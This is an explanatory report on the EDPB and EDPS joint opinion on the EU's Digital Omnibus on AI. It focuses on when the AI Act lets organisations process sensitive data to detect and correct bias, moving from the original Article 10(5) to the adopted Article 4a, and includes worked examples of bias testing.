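# The EDPB and EDPS Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus on AI

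## The Commission's proposal, the two authorities and their opinion

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a proposal to simplify the Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's general law on AI. On 20 January 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), two independent bodies that oversee data protection in the EU, adopted a joint opinion on it, *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They backed the proposal's aim and several of its parts, and asked for changes to others.

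The authorities' two best-known requests concerned sensitive data and public registration. The Commission wanted to let anyone who develops an AI system, or uses one professionally, process sensitive data (such as a person's ethnic origin, health or religion) to find and correct bias. The authorities accepted this in principle but wanted tight limits. They also opposed the Commission's plan to end a duty to register certain AI systems in a public EU database.

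The plan became law, in amended form, about six months later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and has been in force since 27 July. On both of the best-known points, its wording is closer to what the authorities wanted than to what the Commission had proposed. Companies may use sensitive data to counter bias only where "strictly necessary", and the registration duty remains, with a shorter form. This does not show that the authorities persuaded the legislators, because others had sought the same changes. As Niestadt noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, an organisation of European doctors had also asked for both, and civil society groups had campaigned for registration.

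### The AI Act and the GDPR

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even free of charge. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain buys it to fill vacancies, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

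The Act's duties are heavier or lighter depending mostly on what the system is for. The Act bans a few practices outright. The next strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which must meet detailed requirements on data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. A system can be high-risk because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which fall in areas such as biometrics, law enforcement, migration, education, employment and the courts. The applicant-ranking program belongs to this group because it is used in employment. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as an aircraft, a medical device or a toy, that already falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

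Under Article 6(3), a system in an area listed in Annex III is exempt if the provider itself concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The dispute about registration concerns only these exempted systems.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many different systems. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these rules. National market surveillance authorities handle enforcement in most other matters.

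The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, continues to apply to any personal data processed in connection with the AI Act (Article 2(7)). The supermarket chain must therefore comply with the AI Act in how it uses the ranking program and with the GDPR in how it handles applicants' details. It may also have to answer to two regulators, because data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. A member state can, however, have one body enforce both laws. The EDPB and EDPS specify that they are referring to data protection authorities in their GDPR role, whether or not those authorities also hold AI Act powers.

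### What the Commission wanted to change, and why

When the Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, most of the rules on high-risk systems had yet to take effect. Those for Annex III systems were due on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I systems a year later. The memorandum that opens the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives late preparations as the reason for acting. Member states had been slow to designate their national authorities and the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale. Guidance, compliance tools and harmonised standards were also missing. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that tell a company in practical terms how to meet a legal requirement. The Commission argued that these delays risked raising costs for businesses and public authorities and slowing innovation.

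The Commission responded with a set of "targeted simplification measures". The largest would postpone the high-risk rules until standards or other support tools were ready, subject to final deadlines. Other measures went beyond the problem of late preparation. For example, one would remove the duty of providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understand AI ("AI literacy"), and another would extend relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

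The memorandum puts the possible savings at between EUR 297.2 million and EUR 433.2 million. Niestadt gives a slightly different total from the Commission's estimates, up to EUR 429.5 million a year. Of this, EUR 222.75 million comes from the change to AI literacy and between EUR 68 million and EUR 204 million from the postponement. These two measures account for almost all of the expected savings, but the EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change to AI literacy and had misgivings about the postponement.

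The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, the formal study that usually accompanies a major proposal. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Instead, a staff working document set out the costs and the stakeholders' views. Niestadt questioned this, pointing out that the Commission's own guidelines require an assessment whenever it has a choice between alternative policies, and described the consultations as quite brief.

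The European Commission also expected no change in the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendments would leave alone both the range of regulated systems and the "substantive requirements applicable to those systems". This claim was the real point of disagreement between the Commission and the two authorities. It is defensible if taken literally, because a duty to register a system or to train staff is not a requirement that the system itself must meet. But such duties can also protect people, by letting outsiders check a provider's judgement or by making the person operating a system more likely to notice an error. The memorandum does not address this protection, or the fact that a wider permission to process sensitive data is itself a matter of fundamental rights, whatever good the processing may do.

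### Who the EDPB and the EDPS are

The two authorities have similar names but are quite different institutions. The Board is a committee of the heads of the national data protection authorities of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and the EDPS, according to the EDPB's own description, *The European Data Protection Board*. Authorities from the three non-EU countries have no vote, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *European Data Protection Board*. The Board is meant to ensure that regulators apply the GDPR in the same way everywhere. It can take binding decisions only in cross-border cases on which the national authorities cannot agree. Its chair is Anu Talus.

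The Supervisor is a single regulator. The title refers both to the office and to its head, who was Wojciech Wiewiórowski at the time of the opinion. The office monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. An older profile, *European Data Protection Supervisor*, puts their number at more than 60, including the police agency Europol. The office has no such power over private companies. The EDPS works closely with the Board, since it sits on the Board and provides its secretariat.

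Both also advise on legislation, and they wrote the opinion in that role. Article 42 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions, requires the Commission to consult the EDPS on any legislative proposal that affects the protection of personal data, as the EDPS states in *Opinions*. Consulting the Board is optional. Where a proposal is of particular importance for data protection, the Commission "may also" ask for the Board's view, and the two authorities must then work towards a joint opinion. By consulting the Board, the Commission acknowledged that the proposal mattered for personal data. It sent the formal request on 25 November 2025. Article 42, as reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation, allows up to eight weeks for a reply, and the authorities adopted their opinion exactly eight weeks after the request.

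The same text accurately calls the reply "advice", since neither the Commission nor Parliament nor the Council has to follow it. An EDPS official acknowledged to the trade publication PYMNTS that the office's opinions in general are not binding, but said that they carry weight with lawmakers and often affect the outcome of negotiations. An EDPS official is not a fully detached source on the office's influence. The last recital of the amending Regulation notes only that the two authorities were consulted and delivered a joint opinion, without indicating whether it had any effect.

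The authorities also had an interest in the outcome. Under the AI Act, the EDPS is the market surveillance authority for AI systems that EU institutions use, and the Commission was proposing to expand the powers of its AI Office. Several of the recommendations would protect or extend the authorities' role, including one to give the EDPB observer status at the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act. There is also a legal argument for this. As the EDPS recalled in its *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025), the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows the processing of personal data only if an independent authority oversees it. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it is not such an authority.

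### The document and its general test

The opinion is fifteen pages long and has 52 numbered paragraphs. After a short background and some general remarks, the authorities discuss seven subjects. The table summarises their position on each. In the table, a regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system before selling it, and a fundamental rights body is a public authority that enforces EU law protecting fundamental rights, such as the law against discrimination.

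| Subject | What the Commission proposed | How the authorities responded |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data and bias | Let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models use such data | Support in principle, with a stricter test and narrower scope |
| Registration and documentation | End registration of exempted systems; lighten some duties for mid-sized companies | Keep registration; doubts about company size as a guide to risk |
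| EU-level sandboxes | Let the AI Office set them up | Welcome, provided data protection authorities take part |
| Supervision by the AI Office | Give it sole charge of more systems | Some benefit in centralising, but clearer limits needed |
| Fundamental rights bodies | Send their requests for documents through market surveillance authorities | Welcome for a single contact point, which should only pass requests on |
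| AI literacy | Replace the duty on providers and deployers with one on the Commission and member states | Keep the existing duty |
| Start of the high-risk rules | Postpone it | Some reasons accepted; concern about the effect on rights |

The EDPB and EDPS stated that they aimed to assess only the amendments most important for people's rights where personal data are concerned, not the whole proposal. They did not discuss the Commission's plan to drop a compulsory template for monitoring systems after sale, or the extra time it proposed for companies that must mark AI-generated content. Their silence on these points is neither approval nor criticism. The opinion dates from January, so it does not cover what lawmakers added afterwards, such as the amending Regulation's ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent.

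The authorities set out their general test in the fifth paragraph. They support lighter administrative burdens on condition that this does not lower the protection of fundamental rights, particularly the right to data protection. They then warn against reducing existing protection "without careful consideration" of individuals' rights. This warning is weaker than the first condition, because it would allow a reduction after proper reflection. The authorities' more specific positions fit the weaker standard better. They accept a wider use of sensitive data, despite the risks to the people whose data companies would process, because undetected bias could harm many more. They also ask lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties and to make any delay as short as possible, but they do not ask them to reject the postponement.

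The authorities also point out that lawmakers had already lightened the AI Act once, while first drafting it, and cite the Article 6(3) exemption as an example. On this view, the law the Commission set out to simplify was already a compromise between burden and protection, and further cuts would all come from the protection side. Niestadt saw a similar danger in the broader package of digital reforms, where simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations.

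The press release, which the EDPS and the EDPB both issued on 21 January, also combines support with conditions. Talus said that innovation and efficiency "can coexist with maintaining accountability of AI providers". She welcomed the sandboxes and simpler procedures but insisted that data protection authorities keep "a central role" wherever personal data are involved. Wiewiórowski said that "simplification is welcome when it clarifies obligations, empowers individuals, and strengthens trust". He also asked for a clear definition of the AI Office's role, so that it would not interfere with independent supervision of the EU institutions' own AI systems.

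References to the opinion give different dates. The authorities adopted it on 20 January 2026, the date the EDPS lists, and published it on 21 January, the date on the EDPB website. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), a different document with a very similar title, followed on 10 February. It assesses the wider Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws.

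## Why testing an AI system for bias can require sensitive data

A company that wants to know whether its AI system treats ethnic groups differently has to know who belongs to which group. The GDPR generally forbids companies to collect or use such sensitive data. EU legislators tried to ease this conflict with Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias under six conditions. The Commission later proposed to replace that provision.

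### What a bias test measures

Suppose a firm's hiring tool screens 10,000 applicants, all qualified for the job. 9,000 belong to ethnic group A and 1,000 to ethnic group B.

| | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 8,100 | 90% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 8,800 | 88% |

A firm that does not know its applicants' ethnicity sees only the last row, where the approval rate is 88%. It cannot tell from this figure that the tool rejects qualified people from group B three times as often as qualified people from group A (30% against 10%). The overall rate is close to group A's because group A is so large.

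Such a gap does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of a certain ethnic origin, or with another protected trait, at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) points out that the organisation's intent does not matter. It gives the hypothetical example of a tool that picks the fifty best letters from thousands of applications. Half of the applicants have an immigrant background, but the fifty letters all seem to come from white Dutch people. Those numbers are a reason to investigate, and an investigator would need to know the applicants' ethnicity.

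The test also needs enough people. Suppose the firm in the invented example knows of only 50 applicants from group B, and the tool approved 35 of them. The approval rate is again 70%, but with so few people, chance can affect it a lot. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the approval rate and n is the number of people. For 50 people, the margin is about 13 percentage points, so the tool's underlying approval rate for applicants like these could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. With 1,000 people, the margin falls to about 3 points.

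Fifty people would be enough to reveal the gap in this example, because group A's 90% lies well outside that range. But if the gap were smaller, and the tool approved 80% of the 50, the range would run from about 69% to 91%, and the firm could not rule out that the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 people, the smaller gap would be clear.

Small data sets are better for privacy, though, because fewer people have to disclose something personal and a leak exposes fewer of them. The GDPR also requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need, and van Bekkum (2025) suggests in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that a company could often test a representative sample instead of the full data set. But a smaller sample also includes fewer people from a minority. A random sample of 500 from the 10,000 applicants would contain only about 50 people from group B, and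 far fewer from any subgroup of it, such as older women. The firm could include more people from group B only if it already knew who they were.

### Why deleting the trait does not remove the bias

Keeping ethnicity out of the tool does not prevent bias when other information stands in for it. *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020) calls this approach "fairness through unawareness" and notes that many legal standards demand it. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity where ethnic groups live in different neighbourhoods, and so can the university on an applicant's CV. Computer scientists call such stand-ins proxies. They can also hide deliberate discrimination, as in redlining, the practice of refusing loans or other services to whole neighbourhoods.

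Van Bekkum works through a fictional case modelled on a real audit of the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live with their parents receive less money, so the agency uses an AI system to flag students who may have registered a false address. The system considers their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. None of these factors refers to ethnicity. To find out whether they still disadvantage an ethnic group, the agency would have to compare each factor with the students' ethnicity and check whether the factors together predict it, because factors that are harmless individually can together form a proxy.

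In the real case, the auditors had no ethnicity data, so they looked for bias against groups that discrimination law does not specifically protect. Van Bekkum thinks that such a test can give a first impression, but that only sensitive data can reveal an effect on a particular ethnic group.

Removing every proxy is not a good solution either, because a predictor without any data that correlate with sensitive traits may be "virtually useless", according to *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016). In a very large data set, it may even be impossible to find all the correlations in advance.

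### The ban in Article 9 of the GDPR

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data, the sensitive data at issue here. These include data revealing a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Because the ban covers data "revealing" ethnicity, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that a company also may not infer its applicants' ethnicity from other information.

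One purpose of the ban on processing sensitive data is to prevent discrimination. An employer who does not know an applicant's religion cannot easily hold it against them. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes this as a "preventive protection against discrimination", but adds that the ban may be a problem where someone strictly needs the data to detect discriminatory effects. The reasoning behind the ban suits a human decision-maker better than a system that can learn proxies for the sensitive data by itself.

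EU directives prohibit discrimination based on age, disability, sex, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation, but sex and age are not sensitive data under Article 9. A company can therefore normally test a hiring tool for bias against women or older people without an exception to the ban, although it must still follow the GDPR's ordinary rules. Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool was apparently biased against women because the company had trained it on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. Conversely, political opinions and trade union membership are sensitive data, but the directives do not prohibit discrimination based on them.

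### Why the exceptions rarely cover a bias test

Article 9(2) contains exceptions to the ban, which the EDPB and EDPS insist should be narrow. Explicit consent, which looks like the easiest exception to use, is valid only if people give it freely. A job applicant may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. In its guidance on consent, the EDPB considers it unlikely that current or future employees can consent freely.

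Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered a way round this in their original English article of 2023, now a chapter of van Bekkum's doctoral thesis, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company could ask rejected applicants for their consent after it has filled the post. The applicants would have less to fear, but many might still decline, and those who agreed might not be representative of the rest. Collecting more answers in the same way would narrow the margin of error but not remove that distortion. Consent may work better where neither side has power over the other.

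The remaining exceptions have their own obstacles:

- Employers may process sensitive data to meet obligations under employment and social security law, but only where EU or national law, or a collective agreement under national law, authorises it. Dutch law, for instance, lets employers process health data to help sick employees return to work. In 2023 the two scholars knew of no law in the EU that did the same for testing AI systems.
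- The exception for legal claims requires an actual or imminent dispute. A company that tests its system in order to avoid being sued one day cannot rely on it.
- Companies may use data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, in the words of *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*. This might cover a politician's party membership, but it would seldom give a company the ethnicity of a whole pool of applicants.
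- The exceptions for scientific research and statistics, and for reasons of "substantial public interest", require a basis in EU or national law.

The most relevant exception is substantial public interest, in Article 9(2)(g), but a company cannot invoke it just because fighting discrimination is a good cause. A legislator must first adopt a law that is proportionate to its aim, respects the essence of the right to data protection and contains suitable and specific safeguards. The United Kingdom adopted such a law while it was still a member state. Training material from its data protection regulator, the ICO's *Module 4 processing special category data*, lists "equality of opportunity or treatment" among the conditions that count as a substantial public interest. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found no other member state with such a law. In 2013, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency suggested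 that the GDPR should expressly allow the collection of sensitive data to combat discrimination, but the legislators did not adopt the suggestion.

Several specialists in discrimination law had suggested that the GDPR did not prevent organisations from collecting sensitive data to test for discrimination, and one called for people to "myth bust" the idea that it did. Another, Timo Makkonen, expected consent to become the most common basis for collecting such data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius replied that they could find no detailed argument for this view, and went through the GDPR's exceptions to show where each fails. They have the better case on the law as it stood, but the two sides may partly have had different activities in mind. Consent is a more realistic basis for a voluntary workforce survey than for an audit that must link each applicant's ethnicity to the tool's decision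 about that person.

### How well the substitutes work

A company would not need an exception to use real sensitive data if it could test for bias just as well without it. The main alternatives are inferred traits, synthetic data, anonymised data and testing by a trusted third party. There is little evidence on how well they work. VU Amsterdam's *Fairness versus Privacy*, a 2024 article by Sebastiaan Berendsen and Emma Beauxis-Aussalet, describes the alternatives that preserve privacy as "currently understudied".

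A company can guess people's ethnicity from their names or addresses. This is open to the legal objection that an inference about ethnicity is itself sensitive data. Some guesses will also be wrong, which can hide a bias. Suppose the firm in the invented example guesses correctly for 90% of each group, and its errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions. It would label 1,800 people as group B, but only 900 of them would belong to it. The tool approved 630 of those 900 and 810 of the 900 people from group A who were mislabelled, or 80% of the 1,800. The approval rate for people labelled as group A would stay at almost 90%, so a gap of 20 points would look like one of about 10. If the errors depended on something that also affected the tool's decisions, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

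A 2023 method by Bhushan Chaudhary and colleagues generates proxy labels for sensitive traits and is meant to make the real data unnecessary. Van Bekkum doubts that it does, because developers would probably still need real data to check the labels.

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. A company could delete the originals and test on synthetic data instead, but it would first need a representative sample of real sensitive data to generate the synthetic records. Synthetic data therefore mainly shorten the time for which the company holds the originals. Their quality is also uncertain. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, citing a 2022 study by Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, reported that the gain in privacy varied greatly and that the loss of usefulness was unpredictable. This is a serious weakness for bias testing, which depends on the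 very patterns that synthetic data may distort.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymised data, which no longer relate to an identifiable person. A table of approval rates by ethnic group can be anonymous and still show a large gap. But to produce that table, someone must first link each applicant's ethnicity to the tool's decision, which involves sensitive data. Published statistics avoid this step but may describe the wrong people. In the student grant example, figures on ethnicity by postcode would cover the general population and probably not be representative of students with a grant.

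A trusted third party could hold the sensitive data and carry out the test, so that the company never sees the data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest national statistics offices, which have long experience of handling such data, but consider it debatable whether the arrangement would be practical and affordable. Recital 69 of the AI Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), mentions methods that bring the algorithm to the data, which may help because the parties need not transmit or copy the raw data. Of the four substitutes, a third-party test seems the most promising for accuracy, since the tester works with real records. Sensitive data must still be collected, though in a safer place.

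### Arguments for and against an exception

The main argument for an exception, which Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider rather strong, is that it would let organisations find discrimination they cannot now see. They add that regulators and researchers could use the same data to check organisations' systems, although researchers would benefit only if organisations shared the data. They consider it a weak argument that people would trust an organisation more if they knew it tested its systems.

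Collecting sensitive data also carries risks, even when the purpose is good. Both the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights accept that merely storing personal data can interfere with fundamental rights. A leak could reveal people's religion or sexual orientation to strangers, colleagues or relatives. Data can also later be used for a different purpose. The two scholars note that Dutch population registers recorded religion and ethnicity before the Second World War, which made it easy for the German occupiers to find Jewish people. A company might be tempted to use the data for marketing, even if this is illegal. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) concludes that a company would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR if it gathered data to correct bias in recruitment and then used them for advertising.

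Organisations could also use bias testing as a pretext for collecting sensitive data on a large scale. The researchers Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses warned that the burden would fall on the groups the tests are meant to protect, since companies would have a reason to gather more data about them.

Misclassification is also a problem, even when a company asks people directly. People may describe their ethnicity differently from an official form, and the categories differ between countries. The Court of Justice has held that no single criterion can determine ethnic origin. Van Bekkum knew of no established practice for choosing between people's own descriptions and fixed criteria. The choice affects who counts as a member of group B, and therefore the size of the gap.

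These problems made van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius hesitate to support an exception. In 2023 they found it "questionable" whether one was justified yet, because methods for testing AI systems were still in their infancy, but they expected the case for it to become stronger as the methods improved. However, researchers can hardly improve the methods without data to try them on. By 2025 van Bekkum, writing alone about the final AI Act, was more favourable, and suggested that developers might have prevented many past scandals if they had had sensitive data to help them examine their data sets.

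### The original Article 10(5) and its six conditions

Points (f) and (g) of Article 10(2) of the AI Act require providers of high-risk systems to examine the data they use to train, validate and test a system for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The exception in Article 10(5) allowed them to process sensitive data "exceptionally", and only where strictly necessary for this work. Recital 70 classed the work as a substantial public interest, which supplied the legal basis that Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR requires. *It's complicated* (2025) cites Article 10(5) as an example of how the AI Act gives providers rights as well as burdens.

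The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had mentioned safeguards only in general terms, with a few examples. That left providers to decide what was appropriate, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise sees a risk that providers will apply such requirements inconsistently, at the expense of data protection. The final text was more specific. The version of the EU AI Act's *Article 10* from before the 2026 amendment required a provider to meet all of these conditions, in addition to the GDPR's own rules:

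- **(a)** The provider cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- **(b)** The provider sets technical limits on reuse and applies state-of-the-art measures for security and privacy, including pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes).
- **(c)** The provider strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality can see the data.
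- **(d)** No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- **(e)** The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- **(f)** The provider's records explain why it was strictly necessary to process sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

"Strictly necessary" is a demanding test. In *Schecke* (2010), the Court of Justice found a measure unnecessary because less intrusive ones could have contributed effectively to the same goal. From this and later judgments, van Bekkum concludes that providers must define precisely which biases they are looking for and then choose the least intrusive way to examine them. The firm in the invented example would find it hard to justify recording the ethnicity of all 10,000 applicants if a sample would be enough to reveal the gap. Doing so might be easier to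 justify if the firm needed more records to correct the bias or to look for a smaller one.

The conditions address most of the risks critics had raised, but some make testing harder. Condition (d) reduces the danger of leaks but complicates cooperation with outside testers. Van Bekkum reads it as ruling out data-sharing platforms but still letting a provider receive data, at least in anonymised form, from a body that collected them lawfully, such as a statistics office. Condition (e) stops a provider from building a permanent store of sensitive data, but also from keeping the data for a second test a year later. The 2021 draft had covered bias "monitoring" as well as detection and correction. Van Bekkum thinks the legislators left monitoring out to stop providers from processing sensitive data continuously.

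A provider that met the six conditions still needed a general legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, which is required for any use of personal data. Van Bekkum considers the provider's legal duty to examine its data sets the most plausible ground.

The exception was also narrow. On van Bekkum's reading, it covered only bias in the data sets that a provider used for development, not bias from the algorithm's design or from the way a customer used the system. A Greek firm might sell a hiring tool to a Dutch employer without knowing how the tool would affect ethnic groups in the Netherlands. The employer would be better placed to find out, but the exception did not apply to deployers such as the employer, and the AI Act did not oblige them to help the provider.

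The exception also excluded systems that were not high-risk. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the dating app Breeze had to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not high-risk systems, so Article 10(5) would not have allowed the company to use data on its users' ethnicity to do so.

Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Parliament and Council replaced it with Article 4a, which extends the permission to other systems and to deployers.

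## When the AI Act allows sensitive data to be used against bias

Anyone who wants to use sensitive data to look for bias in an AI system must now meet the terms of Article 4a of the AI Act. The Commission, the EDPB, the EDPS and the legislators all accepted that the old permission, which covered only providers of high-risk systems, was too narrow. They disagreed about how far to widen it, and much of the disagreement was over a few words. The best known is "strictly", as they disagreed about whether an organisation may use sensitive data when this is necessary or only when it is strictly necessary.

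### Three versions of the permission

| | Original Article 10(5) | Article 4a as proposed | Article 4a as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | "Strictly necessary" | "Necessary" | "Strictly necessary" |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | No permission | "Necessary and proportionate" | "Strictly necessary" |
| Providers and deployers of other AI systems and models | No permission | "Necessary and proportionate" | "Strictly necessary" |
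| Kinds of bias | Those in Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | The same, but for the new groups only through a vague reference | The same, written out for the new groups |
| The six conditions | Apply | Apply, but with faulty wording for the new groups | Apply to everyone |
| Duty to look for bias | Only for providers of high-risk systems | Unclear for the new groups | Only for providers of high-risk systems |

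Paragraph 1 of Article 4a concerns providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission mostly just moved the old provision here. It kept all six conditions but removed the word "strictly" from the opening sentence and from condition (f), which concerns the provider's records. The European Parliament and Council restored the word in both places.

Paragraph 2 is new and covers deployers of high-risk systems, along with providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The Commission drafted it badly. Its text said that paragraph 1 "may apply" to these organisations and ended with a condition that had no verb and referred to safeguards "set out in this paragraph", although the paragraph contained none. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a set of slides for national officials dated 9 January, clarified that the safeguards in paragraph 1 would also apply to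 the new groups. The adopted version refers clearly to all the conditions in paragraph 1.

The new groups are large. Breeze, the Dutch dating app that could not have used Article 10(5) to check its algorithm for ethnic bias, can in principle use paragraph 2, and so can the provider of an exempted system. Under the old rule, a provider that judged its system not to be high-risk gave up the permission to use sensitive data, so the high-risk label had at least one advantage, which it has now lost.

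The Commission gave little reason for including deployers. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which sets out the thinking behind the proposal, argues only for an extension to other providers. Recital 6 of the proposal did mention deployers, but it argued that systems that are not high-risk can also discriminate, which does not explain why deployers of high-risk systems should be covered. The legislators gave a relevant reason in recital 9 of the amending Regulation, which says that deployers' actions can also result in harmful bias. For example, the supermarket chain that bought a program to rank job applicants might set it to favour people who live near the shop, and so disadvantage an ethnic group that mostly lives elsewhere.

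### Why the authorities supported a wider permission, with limits

The EDPB and EDPS began by comparing two risks. Testing a system with sensitive data creates additional risks for the people whose data is used, but uncorrected bias may harm everyone the system later assesses, and perhaps society as a whole. A test might involve a few hundred people, while a popular hiring tool might assess hundreds of thousands. The comparison favours testing only if the test has a fair chance of finding a bias that someone then corrects, which the authorities assumed but did not defend.

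The EDPB and EDPS also assumed that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. Some systems that legislators left off the list will still harm people. This supports extending the permission to those systems, but not the Commission's proposal to extend it to every AI system and model.

To close this gap, the authorities wanted to limit the permission for systems and models that are not high-risk. It would cover only clearly defined cases in which the risk of harm from bias is "sufficiently serious" to justify using sensitive data, because exceptions to the ban on processing such data should be narrow. This condition follows from the comparison of risks. Where a bias could do little harm, there is little to justify the risk of collecting data on people's ethnicity or health. The authorities did not ask for the condition for high-risk systems, where the legislators had already judged the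 risk to be serious.

They also asked for the strict test to apply to every organisation that relies on Article 4a, and for paragraph 2 to cover only the kinds of bias that providers of high-risk systems must look for under Article 10(2)(f) and (g). The European Commission held almost the same view on this last point, and had told the national officials that the new groups could use the data only for "the same bias detection and correction purpose". The authorities thought the text should make this clear, and said it was of "utmost importance" to avoid confusion about the limits of the permission.

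Finally, they asked for a recital with specific examples of systems or models that are not high-risk but could harm people because of a protected characteristic. They had found none in the proposal or the staff working document. This criticism was fair, because the whole case for the extension is that such systems exist. Examples would also give courts and regulators an idea of how serious a bias should be to justify using sensitive data.

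### "May", and whether anyone has to test

The objection to the word "may" concerns the legal ground for using sensitive data. Anyone who uses such data needs a general legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, as well as an exception from the GDPR's ban. For providers of high-risk systems, van Bekkum considered their duty to look for bias the most plausible ground.

The EDPB and EDPS warned that saying paragraph 1 "may apply" to the new groups was likely to cause legal uncertainty. The groups might gain only the permission, or they might also come under the duty to look for bias, which they could then cite as their legal ground. "May" could even mean that someone still has to decide when paragraph 1 applies. If the legislators meant to extend the duty to all providers and deployers, the authorities said, they should state this clearly and write that paragraph 1 "shall also apply". The authorities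 were not themselves asking for a general duty to test, but they wanted the legislators to decide whether to impose one.

The legislators decided against a duty to detect or correct bias. Under the adopted paragraph 2, organisations "may exceptionally process" sensitive data, and a closing sentence makes clear that the paragraph does not create any such obligation.

Organisations in the new groups therefore usually need another ground under Article 6. A company will probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against those of the people concerned. A public authority can rely on its public task. In both cases people have a right to object, although the organisation can sometimes override the objection.

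For now, even providers of high-risk systems may need such a ground, because their duty to look for bias can hardly serve as a legal ground before it applies. Under recital 9, the permission should be available from the date the AI Act starts to apply, so that providers can prepare. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the legislators postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2028 for Annex I systems.

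The EDPB and EDPS also claimed that data protection authorities would "first and foremost" supervise the use of sensitive data under Article 4a. They reasoned that the article applies the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, so anyone who relies on it must meet all the GDPR's conditions, which data protection authorities enforce. They also cited Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which leaves data protection law intact.

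The reasoning is sound, but it does not give data protection authorities sole charge. Under the amended Article 10(1), the data sets behind a high-risk system must meet the criteria in Article 4a(1), so a market surveillance authority can also check compliance. The claim is stronger for the new groups because no similar provision covers them, but the legislators did not write the claim into Article 4a.

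### The case for a looser text

According to the European Commission's staff document, businesses had asked for the lower threshold so that the test would match the GDPR, which requires only that processing be "necessary" for reasons of substantial public interest. Their request has some logic, because the legislators call the fight against bias a substantial public interest, and a company testing its system would otherwise face a stricter test than other organisations that rely on the same exception.

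Supporters of "necessary" could also have pointed to condition (a), which was in all three versions. It rules out sensitive data whenever other data would be effective, which is most of what "strictly necessary" means. On this view, "strictly" protects hardly anyone but may deter a cautious company from testing at all. The Commission had also added "proportionate" for the new groups and described this to national officials as an additional safeguard.

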